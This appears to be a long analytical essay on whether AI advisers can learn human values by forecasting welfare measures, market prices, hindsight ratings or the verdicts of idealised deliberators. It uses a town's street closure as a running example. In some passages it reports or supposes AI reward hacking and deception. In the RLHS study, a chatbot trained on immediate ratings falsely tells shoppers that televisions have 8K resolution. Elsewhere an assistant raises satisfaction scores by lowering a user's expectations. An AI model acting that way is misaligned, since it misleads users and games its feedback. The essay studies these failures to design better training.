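| Healthy life years | Death rates at each age, combined with the share of people at that age whose health doesn't limit their activities | Income, friendship, and differences in severity on either side of the line | Everyone's healthy year equally, so the old have less to lose |
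| Life satisfaction | The average answer to a question such as "How satisfied are you with your life?", from 0 to 10 | How long people live, and anything they care about that doesn't affect their answer | Whoever answers the survey, usually adults and rarely people in institutions |
| Wellbeing-adjusted life years | Points of life satisfaction added up over people and years; one point for one person for one year is one unit | Anything else that the satisfaction question misses | Everyone whose satisfaction the analyst measures or estimates, including future people if she chooses |

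Life satisfaction and wellbeing-adjusted life years differ most when somebody dies. If a car kills a resident who was less satisfied than average, the town's average satisfaction goes up. Adding up points over years of life avoids this absurd result, because her death removes all the points she would have had. But the analyst then has to decide what score makes a year of life no better than no life at all, which can't be determined from satisfaction surveys. A year at 7 is worth seven units if that score is 0, but only five if it is 2.

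These measures disagree about the street even when everyone accepts the advisers' forecast of four fewer injuries a year and lower shop income. If the town goes by local output, it should leave the street open. (National GDP might barely change if customers shop in the next town instead, so the result depends on the area measured.) The town should close the street if it counts healthy years instead and each injury would limit the victim's activities for six months, because each year of closure would then save two healthy years and the lost income wouldn't count.

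Wellbeing-adjusted life years count both effects. Suppose an injury lowers the victim's satisfaction from 7 to 4 for a year, so preventing four injuries gains 4 × 3 = 12 units. Suppose also that the lost income lowers the satisfaction of 15 shopkeepers and assistants from 8 to 7 for a year, a loss of 15 units. Closure then produces a net loss of 3 units. If the town surveys only its own residents and two of the four victims are visitors, the measured gain falls to 6 units and the measured net loss rises to 9.

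A town could reasonably defend local output because it pays for everything else, healthy years because they count equally for rich and poor, or wellbeing-adjusted life years because they are the broadest measure. Better forecasts wouldn't help the town choose among them.

### What a seven means

Suppose one of the injured residents still limps after two years but again rates his life satisfaction as 7. Fabian (2017), in *The atheoretical invalidity of life satisfaction scales*, argues that the scores cannot show which of three things has happened. He may have adapted and be as satisfied as before. He may have rescaled, so that 7 now means "good for someone with a bad hip". Or his preferences may have drifted from hill walking to chess. Fabian complains that researchers assume an answer while claiming not to.

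How we should judge the injury depends on which of these changes took place. If he has adapted, a defender of the measure can say that the score is correct and that healthy people exaggerate how bad a limp is. If he has rescaled, he has suffered a real loss that the score misses. Researchers could ask him to rate the year before the accident again on the scale he uses today. An answer of 9, where he once said 7, would suggest rescaling, although he might only be remembering the hills too fondly. If his preferences have drifted, then even with perfect information about his feelings, someone has to make a value judgment about whether to count the preferences he had as a walker or the ones he has now as a chess player.

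Adaptation matters more when satisfaction is the reward than when it is only a statistic. An assistant could raise a user's satisfaction score by improving her life or by persuading her to expect less from it, and it would earn the same reward either way if the resulting scores were equal.

Even if everyone used the scale in the same way and never changed how they used it, its steps might not all be the same size. The street calculation assumed that each of the three steps from 7 down to 4 is as large as the step from 8 to 7. If each is a third larger, preventing the injuries is worth 16 units instead of 12, and closure comes out ahead by 16 to 15, even though everyone's answers are the same.

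In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that this problem is nearly universal, because you can reverse almost any finding about happiness by stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others while keeping the answers in order. The most thorough reply is Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), which shows that stretching can't reverse the direction of an effect if the effect moves people the same way at every level of the scale. Closing the street doesn't meet this condition. It puts four more people at 7 or above but fifteen fewer at 8 or above, so the result depends on how much each step is worth.

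How much this matters in practice depends on how unevenly people use the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur ran experiments and concluded that people depart only mildly from equal steps. They then reanalysed 3,163 main estimates from 72 papers on wellbeing in leading economics journals. About 60% of the results can change direction if the scale can be stretched in any way that keeps the answers in order. That falls to about 20% if the stretching is limited to what the experiments make plausible. Results from natural experiments, in which something outside people's control changes their circumstances, were considerably less prone to reversal.

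This is a good answer to the claim that happiness surveys are uninformative, but it helps much less with the exchange rates that made life satisfaction attractive as a standard. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the estimated trade-off between unemployment and income can vary by a factor of ten when the response scale is stretched in plausible ways. The two advisers disagree about the price of an injury by a factor of three. If estimates for injuries are anywhere near as fragile, the advisers can't yet use survey data to determine who is closer, and a better forecaster wouldn't help, because it would predict people's answers without resolving what those answers mean.

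Their analysis also assumes that everyone uses the scale the same way. If shopkeepers reserve 8 for a wonderful life and cyclists give it to an ordinary one, their scores are in different units and can't be added together without converting them first.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues support routine government collection of wellbeing data, but they think these measures have to overcome several problems before they can compete with traditional economic indicators. One problem is that a single question doesn't seem to capture everything people care about. In studies of real or hypothetical trade-offs, people don't always choose the option they expect to give them the highest score.

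Some of those choices may be mistakes. But suppose a woman takes a job abroad because the salary will put her sister through medical school. She expects to be lonely and to rate her life a 6 instead of an 8. Five years later she does rate it a 6, and she says she would go again. An AI rewarded according to her life satisfaction rating would have learned to talk her out of going.

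## The case for forecasting what people will later endorse

Before the woman took the job abroad, an AI adviser could have forecast what she would say five years later if asked whether she had been right to go. Her answer would take account of her sister's medical degree, which her satisfaction rating left out. Nobody would have had to decide in advance how to weigh her loneliness against her sister's degree.

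Her answer is a later endorsement, the verdict people give on a decision after living with its results. An endorsement is an event, so a developer can score forecasts of it like any others. Training an AI on these forecasts comes closer to teaching it about value than rewarding measured welfare does, because an endorsement is itself a value judgement. A recommendation would still need a bridge premise, that she ought to do what she will later endorse. This premise is most appealing when she is the only person affected and will know how things turned out. It is less appealing when a town closes a street, because the town has thousands of residents and few of them will ever study the effects.

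### One decision in ten

Michael Abramowicz designed normative markets to deal with this problem. He described them in his book *Predictocracy* and in guest posts on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy in 2008. He argues that if everybody votes on every decision, the result represents the group, but most voters know little about what they are deciding. A small committee can study each question properly, but its members may not think as the rest of the group would. He proposes that traders forecast what a well-informed member of the group would decide, without being told which member it will be.

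For the town's main street, it would work like this:

1. The town opens a market in a contract that pays one euro if an evaluator rules that the street should close. It adds some money of its own to make good forecasting worthwhile.
2. The price decides. If the contract costs more than 0.50 euros, the town closes the street.
3. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.10, all the traders get their money back and the case ends there.
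4. Otherwise the town picks an evaluator at random, who has to listen to detailed arguments and write a detailed explanation of the ruling.
5. The ruling determines who gets paid.

As in futarchy, the refunds mean a trader still has reason to buy whenever the price is below her estimate. But she expects to earn only a tenth of what she would if every case went to an evaluator, so the subsidy matters more. Because the town uses few evaluators, it can require weeks of work from them.

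Abramowicz claims it doesn't matter if the evaluator then makes a foolish ruling. Suppose the town has 100 possible evaluators, and 70 of them would close the street after studying the case. Traders who know this should pay about 0.70, and the street closes. If the town then happens to pick one of the other 30, the contract's buyers lose their money, but the street stays closed. Replacing one sensible evaluator with a fool can move the price by only 0.01.

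Averaging can remove mistakes peculiar to one person, but not mistakes that many evaluators share. If a false belief about how customers travel turned 40 of the 70 supporters of closure against it, the price would fall to 0.30 and the street would stay open. Abramowicz sees part of this problem. He concedes that "an informed dolt is still a dolt", and suggests drawing evaluators from something like a judiciary, made up of experts whom elected representatives choose. He would also consider delaying rulings by a decade or so, so that the current evaluators' leanings wouldn't matter. Traders in the cases that go to an evaluator would then wait ten years for their money. An AI developer would wait just as long for a training reward, unless it trained the system on old decisions that people have already judged.

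Abramowicz thinks the price could serve as a recommendation to whoever makes the decision now, and he doesn't propose rewriting the American constitution. He calls his book "a technical manual, not a manifesto". In *Predictocracy*, a review of the book on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that Abramowicz had never seen most of the devices in his manual, since he offered no mathematical models, laboratory experiments or field trials. Hanson also disagreed with him about which kind of market should make a government's largest decisions.

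### Wrong about values or wrong about consequences

Abramowicz calls a government run on normative markets a predictocracy. He prefers it to futarchy partly because it can handle small decisions. Closing one street changes a nation's GDP+ so little that the difference between two market prices would be mostly noise, whereas an evaluator can judge the closure in isolation. The evaluator can also weigh things that are hard to measure. Hanson isn't very worried about small decisions, because a futarchy could leave them to normative markets. For the largest decisions, he wants the rule that makes the fewest errors, and he argues in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy* that this is futarchy.

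Hanson's reason is that futarchy's speculators lose money when they are wrong about what a policy will do. In a predictocracy, speculators would instead forecast the ruling of a legislator who wants to please voters, so they would make money by correctly predicting the voters' illusions. The legislator rules later, when more facts are known, but Hanson doesn't expect this to help much because he thinks poorly motivated amateurs misjudge past policies nearly as easily as future ones.

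In his reply on The Volokh Conspiracy, Abramowicz accepted that evaluators might make systematic mistakes that futarchy's traders would avoid. But he pointed out that a legislature might also define GDP+ badly, and he didn't think anyone could say in advance which error would be worse. To illustrate the disagreement, he imagined knowing only two things about a policy: one market forecasts that it will raise GDP+, and another forecasts that people will conclude some years later that it was a bad idea.

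The same test can be applied to the town's street, with the council's welfare measure in place of GDP+. Traders in one market expect closure to raise the measure by 0.04, while traders in the other see a 70% chance that an evaluator will call closure a mistake. Abramowicz would tentatively suppose that the second group had noticed something missing from the formula. Perhaps elderly residents run into each other on the main street, and many of them can get there only by car. Hanson would guess that the evaluators were going to overlook something the closure had achieved. They might notice the empty shopfronts but overlook the four people a year who would otherwise have been hit by a car, because nobody can identify them.

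The two prices can't show who is right, but the town could open another market on what evaluators would rule if they first had to read the injury figures for this street and for similar streets that stayed open. If the forecast chance of regret fell from 70% to 30%, Hanson's explanation would look more plausible. If it stayed at 70%, the evaluators would still be likely to reject closure after reading the figures, and the council should probably look for what its formula left out. Abramowicz's design already includes part of this safeguard, because his evaluators have to hear detailed arguments. Hanson's criticism is therefore strongest against evaluators who face re-election and weaker against a panel of judges, though such a panel may also have less in common with the town.

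In what he called his last word in the debate, Hanson argued again that a formula may smooth out errors in judgements about single cases. He compared this to drawing a curve through scattered measurements. The less accurate you think each measurement is, the simpler the curve should be. Suppose an evaluator would close one street and keep another open, although both have the same number of injuries and the same shop income. A formula that treats the two alike may reflect her values better than her rulings do. But this assumes that the difference between her rulings is an error. If the second street is the quickest way to the hospital, her rulings reflect a real difference that the formula leaves out.

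Neither man had data on how large the two kinds of error are, so they ended the dispute with different guesses. Abramowicz added that he would choose ordinary republican government over either system because of the uncertainty and the difficulty of the transition, but would use both kinds of market for advice.

### A good decision with a bad result

Hanson worried that people looking back would get the consequences wrong. Psychologists have found that hindsight distorts verdicts even when people have all the facts. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from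 it. His doctor decided to operate. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it killed him, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions.

The students rated 140 pairs of cases that differed only in how things turned out. They rated the version with the better outcome higher in 44.3% of pairs and lower in 9.3%. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found larger effects. They also found the bias among participants who said outcomes should not count.

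Outcomes can be fair evidence about a decision when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision maker knew. If injuries rise after the town closes its street, an evaluator may reasonably suspect that the council ignored a warning. Baron and Hershey removed this reason for relying on outcomes by telling the students everything the doctor knew.

This looks like a serious problem for later endorsement, but it does less damage to a forecast than to the unlucky doctor. Traders forecast the verdict before anyone knows how things will turn out, so they have to average over good luck and bad. If evaluators give the verdict v(o) after the outcome o, the expected verdict on an action a is

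Σ P(o | a) × v(o).

This is the formula for expected value with v(o) in place of U(o). An evaluator whose verdict depends on the results supplies something like the missing utilities. The town would gain nothing by waiting for a verdict that would be the same whatever happened.

But her verdicts may be a poor substitute for utilities. Suppose closing the street would also slow down fire engines, creating a 1% chance that a fire kills twenty people. On the students' scale, evaluators give closure a 1 if there is no such fire and −3, the lowest score available, if there is. The expected verdict is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−3) = 0.96, barely below the 1 it would get without the fire risk. An average of 0.2 deaths might well outweigh the four injuries that closure prevents, but the scale is too narrow to reflect that, and a yes/no ruling is even more limited. The town would need evaluators who can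 say how much worse one result is than another, which means putting numbers on values, as futarchy's legislators have to.

### Sixteen films and one judge

In 2024 the idea of forecasting a verdict gained a new name and new supporters. In *From prediction markets to info finance*, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a community that has a decision process everyone trusts but finds it too slow and expensive to use often. He proposed opening a market on what the process would decide and running the process itself in about one case in 10,000. He calls the result "distilled human judgement", after the practice of training a small language model to imitate a large one. He credits the idea to Hanson, who had objected to Abramowicz mainly over using such forecasts for the largest decisions.

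Buterin's general advice, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024), is to "start from a fact that you want to know" and design a market to reveal it. What a trusted judge would conclude is such a fact, even if what is good is not. But when only one case in 10,000 goes to the judge, a trader can expect just a ten-thousandth of the profit she would make if every case did, which is too little to justify an afternoon of research. Buterin expects AI traders to do this research instead, because they can study a question so cheaply that even a market with ten dollars in it could give useful information.

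Kleros, a blockchain project best known for online arbitration, tried the method on its chief technology officer, Clément Lesaege. Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* argues that using a human judge solves the problem of people gaming formulas, because a good result is easier to recognise than to define beforehand. From 5 March to 3 April 2026, 113 people traded on how Lesaege would rate 16 films if he watched them. The rating was a percentile, so 65 meant he liked a film more than 65% of the films he had ever rated. The traders used real money, though Kleros had given many of them $25 or $50 in credit.

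Lesaege then watched five of the films: the three with the highest market forecasts, one drawn at random, and one he chose himself. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026) reports the results.

| Film | Lesaege's rating | Market forecast | Lesaege with his own ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *12 Angry Men* | 27 | 71 | 30 |
| *Bacurau* | 30 | 67 | 55 |
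| *Alien* | 23 | 70 | 55 |
| *Judge Dredd* | 37 | 54 | 57 |
| *Demolition Man* | 76 | 61 | 61 |

The market missed by 32 points on average. Lesaege's own ChatGPT, which had a memory of his tastes and past ratings, missed by only 19. Kleros points out that the market did better than two other forecasts based on public information, the scores on the film site Criticker (38) and a ChatGPT without that memory (about 42). But guessing 50 for every film would have missed by only about 22. The market also ranked the films badly, placing highest the two that Lesaege liked least.

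Lesaege suggested two reasons for the high forecasts. He is more likely to remember films he liked, and therefore to rate them, so a new film is compared with a list of favourites. He is also more likely to watch films he expects to enjoy, but other people suggested the candidates for this experiment. Kleros let him choose the candidates for the second round. Kleros picked the three films with the highest forecasts, which probably also made the errors larger, because traders are likely to have overrated some of those films.

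Five films are too few to show much about markets, and everyone knew who the judge would be, whereas Abramowicz's case for representativeness depends on the judge being unknown. The forecaster who knew the most about the judge's past rulings did best, so an AI that had read thousands of an evaluator's rulings might predict the next one well. It would get the same score whether it understood her reasons or had only picked up her habits.

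People have already applied the method to decisions with more at stake. According to Kleros, a grants round run through Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, set aside $350,000 to distribute in a similar way. People who build AI models forecast how valuable expert judges would find each project, and gain or lose money depending on how accurate they are.

### Rating the advice after opening the box

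Developers can also use hindsight to train an AI adviser. Most chatbots learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate an answer as soon as they have read it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that these immediate ratings reward a chatbot for raising people's hopes. In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, raters see what would probably happen to somebody who followed the advice before they rate it.

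Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and there is a 20% chance that a certain television has it. If a suitable television is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1, buying this one is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average. A chatbot that persuades her that the chance is 90% raises her expectation to 0.8, and she rates the conversation accordingly. Under hindsight simulation, a second AI model simulates the purchase without having seen the conversation. The shopper finds out whether the television has 8K resolution, and her ratings average −0.6 whatever the chatbot told her.

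This works even if the simulation is inaccurate. If the second model wrongly puts the chance at 30%, the average becomes −0.4, but the chatbot still can't raise it by lying about the resolution. It can raise the average only by steering her towards a better choice, at least while it can't influence what she thinks afterwards.

Liang and colleagues tested this by training small language models, with 10,000 examples for each task, to advise customers in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger model played the customer and simulated what happened after each purchase. When the simulated customers gave their ratings immediately, the ratings rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. In one exchange, a chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither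 did. The chatbot trained on ratings given in hindsight told the customer that none of the televisions had it.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to use one chatbot or the other. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned the chatbot and decided whether to buy. Immediately afterwards, people rated the two chatbots almost equally on a five-point scale, giving 3.74 to the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 to the one trained on hindsight. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. The first chatbot's rating dropped to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The researchers measured regret by asking buyers whether they would keep or return the product. The regret rate was 0.64 for the first chatbot and 0.23 for the second.

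Liang and colleagues also scored the purchases without asking anyone's opinion. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose product failed the requirement scored −1. Every other customer's score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. The average score was −0.16 with the first chatbot and 0.43 with the second.

This is good evidence that people give more useful feedback once they know what the advice led to, but weaker evidence that hindsight can teach an AI about value. Both the outcomes and the ratings used in training came from a language model, so the training was not strictly outcome-grounded. The researchers also told participants what to want, so participants could discover that a television lacked 8K resolution, but not that 8K resolution had never been worth wanting. The woman who went abroad might discover that about her salary. Liang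 and colleagues say that decisions with several stages and long-delayed effects will need more elaborate simulations.

### Verdicts that change over the centuries

People's verdicts also change because their moral views do, and an AI trained on today's views may help entrench them. *ProgressGym* (2024) treats this as a technical problem. It provides nine centuries of historical text and 18 language models that represent different periods. Its tasks include keeping up with values as they change, predicting the next change from earlier ones, and managing the feedback loop in which people and AI systems alter each other's values. It also provides simple baseline methods and a public leaderboard for better ones.

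The prediction task is close to forecasting, on the largest scale, what people will later endorse. A model that did it well could warn a legislature that people in a hundred years would probably condemn something it was about to approve. The warning would be useful because later generations may have heard arguments that the legislators haven't. But the historical record shows which views prevailed, and a forecaster earns the same score for predicting a change for the worse as for predicting an improvement. Calling the changes "progress" requires a separate judgement that the later views were better. For most of those nine centuries, only a minority could write, so the texts also leave out most people's views.

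The choice of date can reverse the advice. Suppose that in 1750 someone in Britain had trained two forecasters to advise on the slave trade, rewarding each for predicting how Parliament would later judge it. The one scored on Parliament's position in 1780, when the trade was still legal, would have learned to approve of it, while the one scored on Parliament's position in 1807, when it banned the trade, would have learned to condemn it. Both could have earned perfect scores, even though enslaved people had no vote on either date.

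## The case for forecasting what people would endorse if fully informed

A defender of the endorsement approach can answer that the Parliament of 1780 was a bad judge. Many members knew little about conditions on slave ships, had hardly thought about the trade, or made money from it. A developer could have the AI try to predict what people would say if they knew all the relevant facts and had reflected on them well. The developer would then not need to look for a better date, because this ideal endorsement doesn't depend on when anybody asks. It should also be less prone to outcome bias, because even people who show that bias tend to reject it.

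People can know the facts and still misjudge what is good. John Newton captained slave ships in the early 1750s and saw for himself how the captives lived and died, but he didn't publish his condemnation of the trade until 1788. A forecast of what people would endorse therefore depends heavily on what it means to have "reflected well", which philosophers have defined in several ways.

### Whose approval, and under what conditions

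In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine them all vividly at once. The observer is also consistent, has no personal stake, and feels no love or hatred for particular people. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because defining "right" by the approval of someone who already knows what is right would be circular.

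Peter Railton, writing in 1986 about what is good for one person, replaced the single observer with a better-informed version of that person. In his example, a traveller who feels ill wants milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids instead. Railton asks what the informed self would want for the traveller as he actually is, which can differ from what the informed self would want for itself. For example, a woman deciding whether to work abroad might benefit greatly from a trial month there, even though a fully informed version of her would have no use for one.

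David Lewis suggested in 1989 that something is a value if we would want to want it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. Requiring that we want to want it rules out cravings we wish we didn't have, such as a reluctant smoker's desire for a cigarette.

If one of these theories is true, it supplies the bridge premise, so an AI that could predict the ideal verdict it specifies would be predicting what is good.

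### Kisses, watches and ice cream

Railton's informed self has to know what each possible life would be like from the inside, but having one experience can make another impossible. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls an example from his 1994 critique, in which someone who has already had many kisses can't find out what a first kiss would be like. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that if we changed a person enough for her to take in all her possible lives, it would be unclear why the resulting person's preferences should have authority over the original person's.

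This is a serious problem for defining a good life, but less so for a town choosing between two street layouts, because a resident could try each for a month and learn most of what she needs to choose between them. Sobel still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being available, despite his objection.

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what reason these theorists have to correct people's desires. We replace a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch could never be wrong, even with a flat battery. Likewise, if a person's desires make things good for her, there seems to be nothing to correct. Anyone who insists on correcting them apparently believes that what is good for her doesn't depend on what she desires.

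Sobel replies with an analogy to a taste test. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful experimenter varies the order of the samples and has the taster cleanse her palate between them. The experimenter takes these precautions to give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, without supposing that she has a correct favourite apart from her own reactions. Sobel thinks information likewise gives people an accurate impression of what they desire, and that a desire based on a false picture of something isn't really a desire for that thing. He quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who described what a person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". Enoch evidently was not persuaded, and responded with *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

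Sobel gives a good reason to inform people, but not to make them impartial, and his article deals only with a person's own well-being. A shopkeeper with a perfect forecast of both versions of the main street could still prefer the one that keeps him in business. Firth would remove the shopkeeper's personal stake from the judgement, presumably because other people's interests matter too, which is itself a value premise.

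An AI developer might not need to settle this dispute. Even if Enoch is right that facts about value don't depend on anyone's desires, well-informed verdicts could still be the best way to find those facts. But the developer would then need some reason to trust the verdicts, and she has no independent measure of value to check them against.

She also has to choose among the idealisations, which may give opposite answers. Suppose a mother whose son crosses the main street every day learns everything about its traffic. Under Lewis's test she still loves her son, and when she vividly imagines an accident she might value an avoided injury at 150,000 euros. Firth's test removes that love, and she might then value it at 50,000. If closing the street costs 100,000 euros per avoided injury, she would close it under Lewis's test and leave it open under Firth's. Sobel's standard of an accurate forecast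 doesn't help choose between the tests, because the mother has an accurate forecast under both.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known AI version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety who wanted a goal for an AI far more capable than people. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

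Yudkowsky extends this to all of humanity. The AI should pursue "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. In another of his examples, Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, though he says he wants to protect Steve's victims. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's volition. This idealises Fred by a standard taken from his own hopes, which partly answers Enoch's demand for a reason to idealise. The answer would work less well for a man who was content to go on hating Steve.

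People's improved selves may still disagree, and even one person's may turn out in several different ways. Yudkowsky would have the AI act only where the extrapolated wishes largely agree, weighted by strength, so a settled conviction held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused preference held by 60%. He would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose that our selves after a very long extrapolation would probably treasure cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp today. The AI should then stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but needn't fill our lives with them. When the extrapolation becomes too unpredictable, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

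This caution makes sense for an AI that could reshape the world. It helps the town less, because leaving the street open will injure four more people a year than closing it. Someone still has to decide whether closing the street is an intervention that needs broad agreement or whether the traffic is a harm that needs stopping.

### A brain with unlimited time

Yudkowsky didn't specify how to carry out the extrapolation. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to define a similar idea exactly. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way to work out what is valuable instead of listing the values themselves.

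The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the construction of U, the missing utility function in the formula for expected value. It starts with a mathematical model of one human brain in a specified environment, where the brain spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. U is whatever that brain comes up with. The post compares this to defining a number as how many primes there are below 2^(2^100), which is exact even though nobody could ever count them. An AI wouldn't have to run the centuries of reflection either, if it could work out roughly where they would lead.

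In the LessWrong discussion *formalizing value extrapolation*, a commenter imagined being shut in a box for life to decide whether to cure a man called Brad of cancer. The commenter worried that after ten years the prisoner might be mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the simulated person would have unlimited computing power and could create pleasant surroundings and company. But he conceded that the process might change a person's values. For instance, someone who discovered that he existed only in a hypothetical might change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

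Another objection is that an AI may need more than the definition to work out what U would forbid. Christiano had argued that if we can tell that U would probably forbid torture, an AI that reasons as well as we do can tell this too. The commenter suggested replacing the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a code computed from the data that can't feasibly be reversed to recover it. The definition would still pick out the same U, but an AI that had only the definition couldn't infer anything about torture. It would need other evidence of how people reason, such as real people's judgements.

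Christiano thought his was the first precisely stated goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, but he never claimed to have solved the problem of controlling AI.

### A forecast that never resolves

Training an AI on ideal endorsement of the street closure would run into trouble almost at once:

1. The developer asks for the probability that a fully informed resident would endorse closing the street, and the AI answers 0.8.
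2. The Brier score will be 0.04 if such a resident would endorse closure and 0.64 if she wouldn't.
3. To know which score to give, the developer needs the verdict. But no resident is fully informed, or ever will be, so the verdict never arrives.
4. Without a score, the training software can't tell which way to adjust the model.

Abramowicz's normative markets also leave most cases without a ruling. But a lottery could have sent any of those cases to an evaluator, so the rulings that evaluators do make are fair tests of the forecasts. Forecasts of what a fully informed resident would endorse can't be tested this way, because there is no such resident for a lottery to pick.

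The missing verdict is a political problem as well as a technical one, because an adviser who tells the town "you would agree with me if you knew more" can't be proved wrong. Yudkowsky recognized this problem. He thinks that in everyday life, a helpful person should extrapolate a friend's wishes only as far as the friend would readily accept, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow a person's volition while that person protests.

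A developer can pay some people to deliberate with plenty of time and information, and train a model to predict their verdicts. The model can then estimate what such people would say in the many cases where asking them would be too expensive.

### Buying slow judgements

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried an early version of this in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). Their motivating example was a student looking for video lectures. A website can easily collect clicks and likes, but the student would rather know what somebody thought after spending perhaps five hours checking the lecture's sources. The researchers wanted to combine many fast judgements with a few slow ones. Evans's slides for the project, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, describe an agent that takes whichever action would win the most approval after slow judgement.

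Researchers gave volunteers two tasks. One was to estimate quantities without looking anything up, for example by judging whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. The other was to judge whether a politician's statement was true, with the help of a search engine. Volunteers gave a probability quickly and could revise it twice. They had 15 seconds, then another minute, then three more minutes on the estimation task, and a total of up to eight minutes on the political one. The researchers collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people.

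The models had to predict each person's final probability. On the estimation task, always predicting 50% gave an average squared error of 0.138, and the best model reduced this to 0.098. When the researchers hid about 97% of the slow judgements during training, the best error was 0.112, so the models kept roughly two-thirds of the improvement using mostly fast judgements. On the political task, the best model reduced the error only from 0.137 to 0.123, even with all the data.

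Evans and colleagues concluded, however, that their data were a poor test of predicting slow judgements from fast ones. The two were so similar that prediction was easier than it would be for a hard decision. The most successful method on the estimation task ignored the wording of the question and relied on other people's answers to it, so it can't be used on a question that nobody has answered. According to the subtitle of the project's retrospective slides, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, the project spent a million dollars and produced no conference paper.

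The researchers tested a "clairvoyant" model that knew every correct answer and predicted that everybody would give it with full confidence. Its errors on the two tasks were 0.216 and 0.242, much worse than always predicting 50%, because people were often still unsure or mistaken when their time ran out. A model trained to predict deliberators therefore scores well partly by predicting when people will be unsure or wrong. The researchers could distinguish predicting people's judgments from predicting the correct answers because they had those answers, which they wouldn't have for a question of value. They did begin a third task, asking researchers how useful a paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

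Language models can now understand the questions, which removes one obstacle. The grants round run through Gitcoin uses much the same method, rewarding models that predict expert judges. But a better model doesn't improve the quality of the paid verdicts it predicts.

### From a week to full information

Suppose the town pays 100 randomly chosen residents 1,000 euros each to study the closure for a week. They read the injury records, visit towns that have closed similar streets and question the shopkeepers. The town records their views throughout, then trains two AI models that fit the results equally well.

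| Time spent on the question | Residents in favour of closure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| One day | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| One week | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Full information | never observed | 64% | 38% |

Model A assumes that more reflection would keep moving residents' views in the same direction. Model B assumes that residents would eventually grasp something they can't learn in a week, such as how lonely some elderly people become over ten years when they can no longer drive to the main street. The models lead to opposite recommendations, but they score the same on every verdict the town has obtained.

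The town can use data to check several other steps in the argument. It can test whether the 100 residents speak for the rest by paying another random group, and whether a model trained on other streets works on this one. It can also pay for a month's deliberation, though two more models could then make the same predictions for up to a month and different ones beyond that. It can't test whether what residents endorse after the longest deliberation it has paid for is what they would endorse if fully informed.

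A result about prime numbers shows how that step can go wrong. In 1914 the mathematician J. E. Littlewood proved that a standard formula for the number of primes up to a given number is sometimes too low, even though it has been slightly too high in every case anyone has checked. Nobody has a comparable theorem about where human reflection leads.

The town could still check for problems by giving half the residents the case for closure first and the other half the case against. If the two groups still disagree after a week, reflection may not lead to a single answer. If they converge, that is some evidence for Model A, although both groups could share a blind spot.

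A more ambitious response is to help people deliberate better. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, the research organisation that worked with Evans, connects the experiment to a plan for training fast models on increasingly "amplified" human judgements. In such a plan, people might deliberate with AI assistants, a model would learn to predict their improved verdicts, and that model would assist them in the next round. With enough help, a resident might cover in a week what would otherwise take her years. Each round produces real verdicts, so a developer can score the forecasts against them. But if an assistant talked the residents into a mistake in the second round, later models would learn to predict that mistake and would still score very well.

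## The case that forecasting skill carries over to value questions

A developer might not need to buy verdicts. She could train an AI only on questions whose answers become known, such as who wins an election or whether a rocket launch succeeds, and hope that it becomes a better judge of everything else. The town would then ask it about the street as people ask a sensible friend, without scoring each piece of advice.

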